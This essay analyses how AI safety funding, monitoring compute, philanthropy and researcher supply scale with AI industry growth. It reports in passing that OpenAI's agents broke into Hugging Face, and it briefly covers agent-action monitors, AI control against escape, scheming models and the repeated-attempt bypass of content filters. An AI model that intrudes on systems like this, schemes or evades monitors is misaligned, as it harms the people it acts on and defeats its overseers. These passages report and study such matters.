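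The people who do safety work are less secure. In October OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers, and David Robinson, who led the writing of its safety reports, resigned the same week. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, quotes Robinson's complaint that the AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". Four departures are little evidence about OpenAI's total staffing, and the company may have hired replacements. But Robinson resigned after seeing the response to the July hack from the inside for three months.

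Anthropic's compute figures should eventually give better evidence. The sample week in July came before most of the response to the breaches, so it can serve as a baseline. If safety's share of research compute is well above 6 per cent a year later, the incidents will have had a lasting effect. If the share rises in the autumn and then falls back, the effect was temporary.

### Monitoring grows with use

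Some safety work grows without any accident or promise to prompt it, because the company does it each time somebody uses the model. In August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. The company says its monitors screen every action before an agent carries it out, so twice as many actions require twice as much screening. The monitors checked more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about 21,000 (one in 47,000). A second monitor reads the records afterwards and flags one or two in every thousand for further analysis, according to Infobae.

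Larsen and Dean build the same pattern into their example. When the invented company moves compute from capability research to customers, the share of its compute that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent. The share that runs safeguard classifiers, which are programs that check a model's inputs and outputs, rises from 4 to 11 per cent. The classifiers use about a fifth as much compute as serving customers does, both before and after the move, so classifier compute grows in proportion to use, an elasticity of 1.

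This is probably the clearest case of automatic growth inside the companies, but it may not be enough to keep the risk level. Let agents take $N$ actions a month and let the company spend $k$ on checking each one. Suppose that doubling $k$ halves the number of dangerous actions that get through. Leaving out constants, the number that get through and the total cost are

$$\text{missed} = \frac{N}{k}, \qquad \text{cost} = Nk$$

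If $k$ stays the same while $N$ rises tenfold, the company spends ten times as much on monitoring and misses ten times as many dangerous actions. To hold the number of misses steady, it would also have to raise $k$ tenfold, which would increase the total cost a hundredfold. The required effort therefore grows with the square of use, while automatic spending grows only in proportion to use. Cheaper or better monitors would narrow this gap, and agents that do more harm per mistake would widen it. The cost of developing better monitors, unlike the cost of running them, doesn't rise automatically each time an agent acts.

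## Money from AI fortunes, foundations and governments

AI growth also funds safety through the people it makes rich. When an AI company grows, its shares become more valuable, and some shareholders have promised to give most of their shares to charity. The value of such a gift rises with the company's, without anyone having to campaign for a larger one.

Only a small part of that value reaches safety researchers in any year. Let $V$ be the value of an AI company, $q$ the fraction of its shares that people have promised to charity, $r$ the fraction of the promised wealth that donors pay out each year, and $s$ the fraction of those payments that goes to safety. The yearly amount for safety is

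$$G = V \times q \times r \times s$$

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL. Roughly 20 per cent of its shares will go to public purposes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. If donors pay out a tenth of that wealth each year, and a twentieth of the payments goes to safety, safety gets $1.5 billion a year, or 0.1 per cent of the company's value. As long as the three fractions $q$, $r$ and $s$ stay the same, doubling the company's value doubles the safety money (an exponent of 1), but people set all three fractions and can change them.

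### What outside funders give now

Most of the money donated to AI safety so far has come from older fortunes. Coefficient Giving, still the largest funder by far, mainly spends the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, as much as in all of 2025.

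These commitments have grown about 2.4-fold a year. Epoch AI found that capital spending grew 72 per cent a year, so the exponent is about 1.6, higher than any estimate for safety staff. But a commitment can cover several years. Redwood Research, a laboratory that works on keeping AI systems under control even if they try to escape it, will get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI will get $68 million over three. If the average grant lasted one year in 2024 and lasts two years now, yearly spending has only tripled since 2024, and the exponent is about 1.0.

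Coefficient Giving has two reasons for the increase. Many experts now think AI could transform the world within a few years, and the head of the foundation's AI grantmaking also expects this sooner than before, partly because AI companies' revenue has grown so fast. The foundation also expects a wave of new donors and wants safety organisations to be ready for them, since hiring and planning take time. Both reasons come from the industry's growth, but the extra money is still field-building because it depends on people who decided about ten years ago that AI risk mattered. Another foundation could see the same revenue figures and give nothing to AI safety.

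Donors who expect the wave of money have a reason to give before it arrives. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes an argument by Jeff Kaufman, who runs a biosecurity project, that a dollar is worth more to a charity now if a lot more money is coming next year. If every doubling of a charity's budget does the same amount of good, a dollar given when the budget is $2 million does four times as much good as one given when it is $8 million.

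Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), compiled by an online platform for charitable grants, has estimates for the other main funders. The figures are in millions of dollars:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
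| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| Six smaller funders | 32 | 93 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than Coefficient Giving's own because it includes a second fund for catastrophic risks. The total more than triples in a year, but it counts some money twice because these funders also give to one another. Some of the 2026 figures are only targets. Longview's $200 million, for example, comes from hiring material that it has since taken down. Two other funders' figures are well above their earlier forecasts. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63 million in grants in its main 2026 round after estimating $14 million to $28 million. Lightcone Commons, which started in July, first expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its opening round and now expects about $45 million.

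Even $1.9 billion is not much more than the value of the compute that Anthropic alone may be using for safety research, which is about $1.4 billion a year at the rate estimated for the third quarter of 2026.

AI companies also give money to outside researchers, but this giving hasn't reliably grown with the companies. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, set up a safety fund of a little over $10 million. Manifund reports that the fund has announced no new grants in 2026 and seems to be winding down, although developers' revenue has grown many times over since 2023. By contrast, in October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised compute worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

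### The promises at Anthropic

Much larger sums depend on Anthropic's shares. The company's seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, a pledge worth $112 billion at the price set for the stock market listing, KSL reports. In early 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer estimated the pledge at $37.8 billion. Since then the company's value has risen almost fourfold and the pledge's value threefold. If the earlier estimate of the founders' stakes was right, the exponent is about 0.8. It could be below 1 because companies raise money by selling new shares, which increases the company's total value without making existing shareholders richer.

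Anthropic employees can also promise shares to charities of their choice. The company adds three shares for each one given by longer-serving employees and one for each given by newer staff. *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* (UA.News, relaying TechCrunch's reporting) estimates that employees may have promised about $23 billion and that the company may add about $53 billion. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Bradley Olson, Axios, 2026) reports that roughly half of the employees take part.

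The company's own promise has the strongest link to growth. In October 2026 Anthropic said it would put 5 per cent of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. Its board may add another 2 per cent of the shares for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value. Suppose that the rises compound, so that each one starts from the last threshold, and that the board always adds the full 2 per cent. After $n$ rises, the fund's value has grown by a factor of

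$$(1 + 0.4n) \times 1.5^{n}$$

Two rises make the fund about four times as valuable while the company grows 2.25-fold, an exponent of about 1.7. UA.News gives the listing price of $83 a share as the baseline and says the fund started with nearly 850 million shares. If the total number of Anthropic's shares doesn't change, the fund grows as follows:

| Rises of 50% | Share price | Growth of company | Fund's stake | Fund's value | Growth of fund |
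|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $83 | 1 | 5% | $71 billion | 1 |
| 1 | $124.50 | 1.5 | 7% | $148 billion | 2.1 |
| 2 | $187 | 2.25 | 9% | $286 billion | 4.05 |
| 3 | $280 | 3.4 | 11% | $524 billion | 7.4 |

If each rise is instead half of the original $83, the second threshold is $166, and the fund grows 3.6-fold while the company doubles.

Anthropic hasn't reserved any of this money for safety. The Straits Times lists donations to non-profits, direct payments to particular groups of people, and help with AI's effects on jobs as possible uses. The first announced commitment is $200 million to study the impact on workers. Bradley Olson reports that Anthropic will keep its AI safety research inside the company. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* says this is because the research has commercial value as well as public benefits. It also stresses that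 the extra shares are discretionary. The board could add none after a 50 per cent rise, and the fund would then grow only as fast as the share price.

### How much of the money goes to safety

The best-known estimate of the coming money is by Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe. In May 2026 she calculated that the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion of new charitable wealth (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). If donors spent a tenth of it each year, all causes together would get $37 billion a year. Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, told Smith that this would be like adding four or five Gates Foundations, though still less than a tenth of American giving.

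If safety got 5 per cent of the $37 billion, the new money would equal the total that the funders in Manifund's bulletin expect to give in 2026. Some existing funders give safety a much larger share. Coefficient Giving is on track to spend $2 billion in 2026, and about half of its money now goes to AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns 26 per cent of OpenAI, had announced $815 million of commitments by September. In June it was finalising at least $130 million of grants for "AI resilience", equal to about 16 per cent of those commitments. But that programme also covers biological security, computer security and AI's effects on young people, and by November the foundation hadn't published a list of the grants.

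The payout rate is less encouraging than the safety share. By late September the OpenAI Foundation had paid out nearly $200 million for all purposes, according to Manifund. Bradley Olson values its stake in OpenAI at about $130 billion. That estimate implies that the company is worth $500 billion and is probably out of date, but even on that low figure the foundation had paid out only about 0.15 per cent of its wealth. The foundation is young and its spending will surely rise, but it is still far below Ransohoff's figure of 10 per cent a year. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy quoted by KSL, says few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". If the AI fortunes paid out 1 per cent a year instead of 10, a 5 per cent share for safety would come to $185 million, a tenth of what the present funders expect to give in 2026.

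Other causes are preparing for the money too. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, has been stocking up on phones so it can reach many more people. In *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare*, Woo describes similar preparations among charities for animals and other overlooked causes. *Live models and dashboards of anticipated AI wealth* (2026), which tracks these donations, lists a $60 million commitment by the OpenAI Foundation to AI forecasting for small farmers.

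Many of Anthropic's employees have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where each dollar does the most good. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that these employees will give a lot to AI safety, but effective altruists also fund global health and animal welfare. In July, Coefficient Giving, which grew out of the movement, raised its commitment to GiveWell, a funder of global health charities, to $1 billion.

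### Waiting for the shares

Anthropic's founders and employees can't yet sell most of their shares. Companies that go public usually make insiders wait, so that heavy selling doesn't push the price down. Employees could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35 per cent after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. For later sales, they must fix the number of shares, the price and the date at least 30 days ahead, and in many cases 60. The founders have to wait longer, and can transfer up to 29 per cent of their holdings from about May 2027 and the rest from about November 2027, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*.

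Suppose a founder gives shares to a foundation in May 2027, the foundation takes six months to choose a safety organisation, and the organisation takes a year to hire. The new researchers start work in late 2028. If the shares only become available in November 2027, the researchers start in the middle of 2029. If very dangerous models are as close as Karnofsky thinks possible, this money could easily arrive too late to help make them safe.

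Some of the money will become available sooner. In early 2026 Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares, Transformer reports. But some may take longer to reach charities, because employees can give shares to donor-advised funds, which hold the money until the donor recommends a grant. Kumar Garg, who runs an organisation that matches donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that putting charitable money to work is "not an automatic step".

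### Donors with ties to the companies

People who got rich from an AI company may prefer safety work that doesn't hold the company back. Transformer suspects that little of the Anthropic money will go to groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns to stop the development of more powerful AI. If so, total safety funding could grow in proportion to AI investment (an exponent of 1) while the budgets of such groups didn't grow at all (an exponent of zero).

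Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American branch, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, but he and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving said it would by default donate its stakes in AI companies to a malaria charity. These steps address the financial motive but can't do much about friendships or shared opinions. Transformer, whose journalists cover the question, discloses that it gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving.

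Financial ties matter most when the money goes to people who are supposed to check the company. Anthropic's February 2026 policy requires outside reviewers of its safety claims to have no financial interest in the company. Soon afterwards, Karnofsky pointed out that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations to the non-profits that might do the reviewing. A reviewer that kept donated Anthropic shares would gain whenever the share price rose, and one that sold them might still hope for more donations. A grant from the Public Benefit Fund would be no more independent, since Anthropic owns the fund outright.

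Some funders avoid the problem. The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees and expects to direct around $100 million in 2026. Jaan Tallinn, who provides just over half of the money in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, lists speed limits and off-switches for AI among his priorities. These sources are small compared with $37 billion a year, so the new money could make safety research as a whole more dependent on the industry even if every independent funder kept growing.

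### If AI shares fall

The promises lose value when Anthropic's shares fall. A few days after the listing, finanzen.at's *When Can Anthropic Insiders Sell?* (2026) showed the shares down 8.5 per cent. A fall of that size cuts the value of the co-founders' promise by nearly $10 billion, about five times what all the funders in Manifund's bulletin expect to give in 2026.

How much a fall in AI companies' value would harm safety depends on its cause. If AI progress stalls, the companies lose value, but the amount of safety work needed also stops rising, so less money may be enough. If a rival overtakes Anthropic, Anthropic's shares fall while AI remains as dangerous as before. A serious accident would be worse, because it could destroy much of the money just as people came to see the need for it. Donors can protect themselves by selling early and buying other investments, but their money then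 stops growing with the AI industry.

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, worries that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' share prices. Her main example is Redwood Research, which helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But Redwood's money has come from Coefficient Giving, and so mostly from Facebook shares. Her concern therefore describes the next few years better than the present.

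The safety field has lost a large donor before. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, so did its Future Fund, which had promised grants to many charities linked to effective altruism. Some charities never received the money, and others faced demands to return it. Transformer argues that Anthropic differs from FTX because it has a real product and real revenue. Kaufman adds that nobody could reclaim gifts of honestly earned shares, even if the whole industry collapsed. A crash in AI shares would therefore reduce future grants, but charities could keep the money they had already received.

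### Government money

Taxes fund government institutes, the best known of which are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both test advanced models. AI growth may well raise tax revenue, but no rule gives the institutes a share of it. Politicians set their funding, and political interest can rise or fall while AI keeps advancing. In 2025 the Trump administration dropped the word "safety" from the name of the US institute, which had been called the AI Safety Institute.

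If the required effort doubles every year, an institute with a fixed budget meets half as much of the need after one year and an eighth as much after three. It can catch up only if politicians approve a large increase, which usually takes a scare or a campaign.

The institutes provide modest sums for outside research, and some of the money is private. The UK institute's Alignment Project has a little over £27 million for research on making AI systems do what their developers intend, which is less than Coefficient Giving's latest grant to Redwood Research. The project's backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropic funders. In the United States, CAISI works with DARPA, the military research agency, and the National Science Foundation on a programme called AI Forge, which offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work. Manifund describes both schemes.

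The industry's growth can also weaken government institutes, because AI companies and institutes compete for the same people. Berger told Smith that the institutes have struggled to keep staff. He has some interest in saying this, since he runs a foundation that offers to fill the gap, but simple arithmetic supports the claim. If AI companies double their salaries and an institute has to match them from a fixed budget, it can afford only half as many people.

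## Whether researchers can be found as fast as money

The main funders of AI safety expect to give about $1.3 billion more in 2026 than they gave in 2025. If a researcher costs $300,000 a year, including equipment, that would pay for about 4,300 more people. The whole field had only about 1,100 in September 2025. Some of the money will go to compute, and some covers several years, but if funders spent even a quarter of it on hiring this year, the field would have to roughly double. If too few qualified people are available, employers will bid against each other for those already in the field, and the extra money will increase pay more than it increases the amount of research.

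### How pay absorbs money

The elasticity of researcher supply measures how strongly the amount of qualified research work responds to pay or to funding, and the two give different figures. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, starts from the fact that, if salaries are the only cost, spending $E$ equals the number of researchers $N$ times their average wage $w$. Suppose $N$ grows as $w$ to the power $\eta$, so that $\eta$ is the elasticity with respect to pay. Then

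$$E = Nw \propto w^{1+\eta}, \qquad N \propto E^{\,\eta/(1+\eta)}$$

and a doubling of funding has these effects:

| $\eta$ | Rise in pay | Rise in research work | Elasticity with respect to funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 59% | 26% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 41% | 41% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 19% | 68% | 0.75 |

If the number of researchers can't change, doubling the money doubles their pay and adds no work. Safety research can therefore grow more slowly than AI investment even when its funding keeps pace. If each 1% rise in pay brings in 1% more researchers ($\eta = 1$), a tenfold rise in funding produces only 3.2 times as much research. Funding that grows in proportion to investment ($a = 1$) then produces research that grows with an exponent of only 0.5.

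Romer thought the supply of scientists might respond very little to pay, partly because students don't know what scientists earn. When his research assistant asked 60 leading American graduate departments in science and engineering for information, none sent figures on their graduates' pay. Seven of ten business schools included such figures in their application packs.

### What happened in other sciences

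Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used wage survey data and found that American government spending on research raised scientists' pay significantly, particularly for people in defence-related work such as physicists and aeronautical engineers. Postrel (1999), in *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, reports that the data ran from 1968 to 1994, and that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, got no such rise. The result is therefore less likely to be due to something that affected all engineers.

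Postrel wrote in a column that most of the money went into higher salaries. In his own summary, Goolsbee wrote only that a significant fraction did, and that the usual estimates of how well research subsidies work may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. Even if an estimate is 50 per cent too high, the actual benefit is still two-thirds of the estimate.

The budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, or by 76 per cent after inflation, and then stopped growing. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) reports that the number of senior faculty in the life sciences grew by 13 per cent during the boom. The number of postdocs, who have a doctorate but usually work in someone else's laboratory, grew by 18 per cent, and much of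 that increase came from scientists born abroad. The number of researchers in these two groups therefore grew by only roughly 0.2 to 0.3 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in NIH funding. This estimate is rough because the NIH isn't the only body that pays life scientists.

The rest of the money seems to have gone into larger grants. Between 1997 and 2003 the number of new research grants rose by 30 per cent and their average size by 59 per cent, so their total value roughly doubled. A larger grant can pay for equipment or another assistant as well as higher wages, so the 59 per cent can't be read as a rise in wages alone.

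Freeman and Van Reenen found it hard to show that the doubling had produced more science. Biomedical publications from American laboratories kept growing at a steady rate. An earlier study they cite compared scientists who had just won an NIH grant with others who had just missed one, and found that the grant had only a small effect on output. But nobody knows how much research would have appeared without the extra money, and a count of articles doesn't measure their quality.

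The budget stopped growing after 2003, and by 2007 it was 6.6 per cent below its 2004 level in real terms. More researchers were competing for fewer grants, and many submitted several proposals to keep their laboratories open. The success rate for new proposals fell from 24 per cent in 2003 to 16 per cent in 2006.

People who train during a boom are especially at risk of not finding a job in the field when it ends. A field of 1,000 people that loses 5 per cent of them each year needs 50 newcomers a year to stay the same size. To reach 2,000 people in four years, it needs 300 newcomers in the first year and nearly 340 in the fourth. Once it stops growing, it needs only 100 a year, so most of those who started training in the last year of the boom will have to look for work elsewhere.

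Freeman and Van Reenen recommend raising research budgets gradually, because disruption grows faster than the increase in budget. If disruption grows as the square of the yearly increase, adding 100 researchers in one year causes four times as much disruption as adding 25 a year for four years. Their advice assumes that research is about equally useful whenever it comes. If very dangerous AI systems may be only two or three years away, the safety field could reasonably accept a lot of waste to grow sooner.

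### Many applicants, few places

AI safety doesn't lack people who want to join. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is a fellowship that places newcomers with experienced researchers for about three months. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these figures for its summer 2026 cohort:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
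| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor's team | 189 | 9% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 6% |

MATS made its biggest cut, of 1,187 people, before any mentor read the applications, to reduce the pool to a size that mentors could review. The 63 people whom mentors ranked but didn't offer a place went on a waiting list. So the low acceptance rate doesn't mean that only 6 per cent of applicants were good enough.

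MATS has more mentors than it did in 2022, but each takes fewer fellows. The summer 2022 cohort had 31 fellows and 7 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2022*. A cohort now has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, so the average has fallen from more than four fellows per mentor to slightly more than one. At the old ratio, MATS could train over 400 fellows at a time. Mentors may now give each fellow more attention, or their jobs at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI may leave them less time. In either case, MATS needs more of their time.

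Money is a smaller obstacle at this stage. MATS gives each fellow a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of compute, plus housing and meals. Stipends and compute for another thousand fellows would cost about $43 million, a little over 2 per cent of what the main funders expect to give in 2026.

MATS says that 75 per cent of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. Many of them might have found such work anyway, since MATS picks people who are already strong candidates. Successful alumni were also probably keener to reply to its survey of 123 alumni in 2025, and MATS treats the results as an upper bound on its effect. If MATS runs two cohorts a year and three-quarters of the fellows stay in the field, it brings in about 180 people a year, or 16 per cent of the 2025 field. That is a large contribution from one programme, but only a fifth of the 900 or more people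 the field would have needed to add in 2026 to match the growth in the technology companies' capital spending.

Some potential recruits need an income while they change careers. Coefficient Giving used to make grants for this, but in September 2026 it handed the programme to BlueDot Impact, which introduces people to AI safety. Manifund expects BlueDot to give about $11 million in 2026. At $50,000 each, that would support about 220 people.

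### People who can lead research

Newcomers who can run an experiment that somebody else designed can't necessarily decide which experiments are worth running, so hiring many more of them adds little if nobody has time to direct them. Scientists in American biomedicine take a long time to become independent, and Freeman and Van Reenen report that those who won their first major NIH grant in 2005 were 43 on average. People in AI safety can become independent faster. MATS, a training programme that has existed only since late 2021, reports that about 10 per cent of its alumni have co-founded organisations or research teams.

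Even so, the number of leaders may grow slowly. Suppose a field has 100 leaders, each trains two newcomers a year, and a tenth of the newcomers can lead a team after three years. The number of leaders then grows by about 14 per cent a year, however much funders spend. The one-in-ten share is close to MATS's figure, but the other numbers are guesses. The field can also recruit leaders who trained elsewhere, as funders are trying to do.

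Coefficient Giving says, "There are more promising projects than there are people to work on them". In September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind to find founders for new safety organisations, and it thinks many suitable people now work at frontier AI companies. It has also made very large grants to leaders it already trusts, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. These grants are consistent with a shortage of leaders, but also with a simple preference for large grants. A founder who leaves a company's safety team to start a new organisation does not add to the number of researchers in the field.

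Organisations also need time to expand, as Coefficient Giving points out. A new team leader has to find staff before she can train them, and she does less research herself in the meantime. Funders can also struggle to expand. Coefficient Giving named its own staff time as the main limit on its impact and said it was hiring aggressively, but by mid-October its careers page listed no open jobs, according to Manifund.

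One organisation can sometimes grow almost in proportion to its money. Epoch AI, for example, is roughly tripling its capacity with a grant that raises Coefficient Giving's yearly support at least 2.7-fold. But Epoch can hire people away from other employers, and hires from within the field don't make the field larger.

### Competing with the companies on pay

Estimates of how people respond to pay also show the difference between one employer and a whole field. The economist Lehr estimated how easily a company can attract or lose inventors by using movements in its share price, which lead it to hire more or fewer of them. A company that cut its inventors' pay by 10 per cent would lose about 26 per cent of them, which makes $\eta$ about 2.6. Most of those people would presumably go on inventing somewhere else, so $\eta$ for all inventors must be much lower.

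A non-profit that raises salaries can therefore probably attract researchers, and Coefficient Giving encourages the groups it funds to budget for higher pay. This helps the field if the new staff previously worked on making models more capable, but if they come from another safety team, the money has mainly raised salaries. Some roles outside the companies already pay well. Manifund reports that the organisation that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds advertises engineering jobs at $250,000 to $350,000.

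Goolsbee found that government spending made scientists more expensive for companies that received none of it. In AI, companies spend the most, and non-profits have to pay the resulting wages. Suppose safety funding grows in proportion to investment $I$ while researchers' pay grows as $I^{0.3}$. The number of researchers it can pay for then grows only as $I^{0.7}$, even if any number of people would take the jobs at that pay. The 0.3 is only an illustration, but if pay grows at all, the number of researchers grows more slowly than the funding.

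The wealth of company employees might eventually increase the supply of safety researchers. An engineer whose shares have made her rich can afford to take a lower-paid safety job, and some may leave to start safety organisations of their own, though nobody yet knows how many will.

### How fast researchers change field

If machine-learning researchers can move into safety quickly, the field doesn't have to wait for universities and fellowships to train new people. The rise in safety papers by authors with no known link to the field suggests that many of them can. They already know how to train and test models, and some safety topics require little new equipment.

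Evidence from medicine is less encouraging. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used NIH data to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change topics, and found that even a small change required a substantial amount. However, he also found that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, and that this might more than offset the extra cost.

*Scientist-led or mission-oriented* (2019), a related LSE article, compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning funding differed because of unrelated budget limits. Winners published more than losers, and their work was closer to the funder's aims, but both effects faded after four to five years. If machine-learning researchers behave the same way, a burst of grants could bring many into safety who later leave, and the short-run response would overstate the lasting one.

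Coefficient Giving is trying to recruit people from outside AI research. It gave an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation, but the mathematicians will need more time than that to learn the subject.

### The short run and the long run

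Van Reenen (2022), in *Innovation and Human Capital Policy*, thinks the supply of research workers is hard to expand quickly but unlikely to be completely fixed, especially since scientists can immigrate. Over decades it can expand a great deal. Finland rapidly enlarged its technical universities in the 1960s and 1970s, and people who grew up near one were more likely to become engineers. In South Korea, the number of researchers per thousand employees rose from 6.3 in 2001 to 15.3 in 2018. This 2.4-fold rise took 17 years, whereas AI capital spending growing at 72 per cent a year rises as much in about 20 months.

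Over a year or two, doubling safety funding probably raises the amount of research by only a quarter to a third, an elasticity of about 0.3 to 0.4. This estimate is slightly higher than what the NIH boom produced because AI safety has plenty of applicants waiting. The number of newcomers should grow by much more than this, and the number of leaders by less. Over five to ten years, the elasticity could approach 1 if funding doesn't stall as it did at the NIH, because newcomers can become leaders and machine-learning researchers have time to move into safety.

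These are judgements, since nobody has measured the elasticity for AI safety. The highest estimate for donor money is an exponent of about 1.6, for Coefficient Giving's commitments. At the short-run figures, even that would become only 0.5 to 0.6 for research work. Safety organisations could do better if they could spend the money on AI systems that can do a researcher's job.

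## Catastrophic risk or product safety: what the resources are spent on

The AI safety field may grow quickly without more people working on catastrophic risks. If the field triples in size while the share of its people working on those risks falls from 60 to 20 per cent, the number working on them stays the same.

Catastrophic-risk work is safety work aimed at very large harms, such as loss of control over AI systems or their use in making weapons. Product safety work deals with everyday faults and misuse of current products, such as a chatbot that insults a customer or invents a refund policy. Catastrophic-risk work can become a smaller share of the field even if no one cuts it. Suppose investment rises tenfold, product safety work grows in proportion, and catastrophic-risk work grows with an exponent of only 0.3. A field that starts with 60 people on catastrophic risk and 40 on product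 safety ends with about 120 and 400. The exponent $a$ for the whole field is about 0.72, more than twice the exponent for catastrophic-risk work.

### Work that has a buyer

Customers pay to avoid failures they experience themselves, so companies earn money from refusals, reliability and content filters. Research on whether a future model might deceive its developers has no such buyers, at least until a model deceives a customer.

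Some product safety work also helps prevent catastrophe. Training a model to refuse one kind of request makes it easier to train it to refuse others, and a defence against jailbreaks protects both kinds of refusal. But preventing catastrophe requires a much more reliable defence. A filter that stops 99.9 per cent of bad requests would probably satisfy a shop, but someone who wants a weapon can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success, he has a 63 per cent chance of getting through within a thousand attempts. Customers may therefore pay to have a filter invented but not to make it strong enough to prevent catastrophe. This fits Karnofsky's account of why Anthropic needed a written policy.

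Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) examined these incentives in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They asked whether each of 11 kinds of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Training on human feedback helps with all three, because it makes chatbots less offensive, less likely to break the law and much more helpful.

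Research on "model organisms", which are models deliberately built with a dangerous trait such as deceptiveness so that researchers can study it, gets few resources. The work could alarm the public and encourage regulation. It could also make a company easier to sue, since a company that has demonstrated a danger can't claim ignorance of it. Companies may have less reason to study harm from several AI systems interacting, because it may be unclear whose system is to blame. Research on stopping models from seeking power could make them less useful, because some tasks, such as managing a supply chain, require some of the same persistence.

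Delaney and colleagues predicted that companies would keep neglecting model organisms, interactions between AI systems, and "safety by design" (finding fundamentally safer ways to build AI). But they expected more work on honesty, control (preventing harm from a model even if it has aims of its own), and, if models began to show it, power-seeking. Commercial incentives can therefore support some catastrophic-risk work, but often only after the danger has appeared or outsiders have shown that a method works. The analysis leaves out the values of founders and employees, which may lead a company to do more than commercial incentives alone would.

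### The topics of the conference papers

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, the source of the conference figures given earlier, sorts its 2,328 safety papers into 17 topics. The table groups them by a rough judgement of who would want the work:

| Likely use | Topics and number of papers | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly useful in products | Alignment training 457, adversarial robustness 298, red-teaming 286, safeguards 199 | 1,240 | 53% |
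| Useful for both purposes | Interpretability 657, scalable oversight 164, monitoring 53 | 874 | 38% |
| Mainly catastrophic risk | Dangerous-capability evaluations 55, scheming and deception 34, control 9, model organisms 5, biological risk 3 | 106 | 5% |
| Other | Multi-agent safety 45, agent foundations 27, policy and governance 26, strategy and forecasting 8, AI welfare 2 | 108 | 5% |

Adversarial robustness is resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail, and red-teaming is the search for such inputs and other weaknesses. Scalable oversight means supervising a model whose work people can't easily check. A scheming model pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones. There are 19 papers on interpretability for every paper on scheming and deception.

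The topics have moved towards catastrophic risk, though. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Work on dangerous capabilities, scheming and monitoring has risen from around zero to about 5 per cent of safety papers. The conferences accepted only 114 safety papers in the four years to 2022, so nearly all of the 106 papers in the third row must be more recent.

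This trend is inconclusive because the count excludes much product safety work, such as research on truthfulness and fairness, from its safety class. It also misses much of the specialised work on catastrophic risk, which appears in workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts. Five conference papers on model organisms therefore don't mean that only five teams have studied them.

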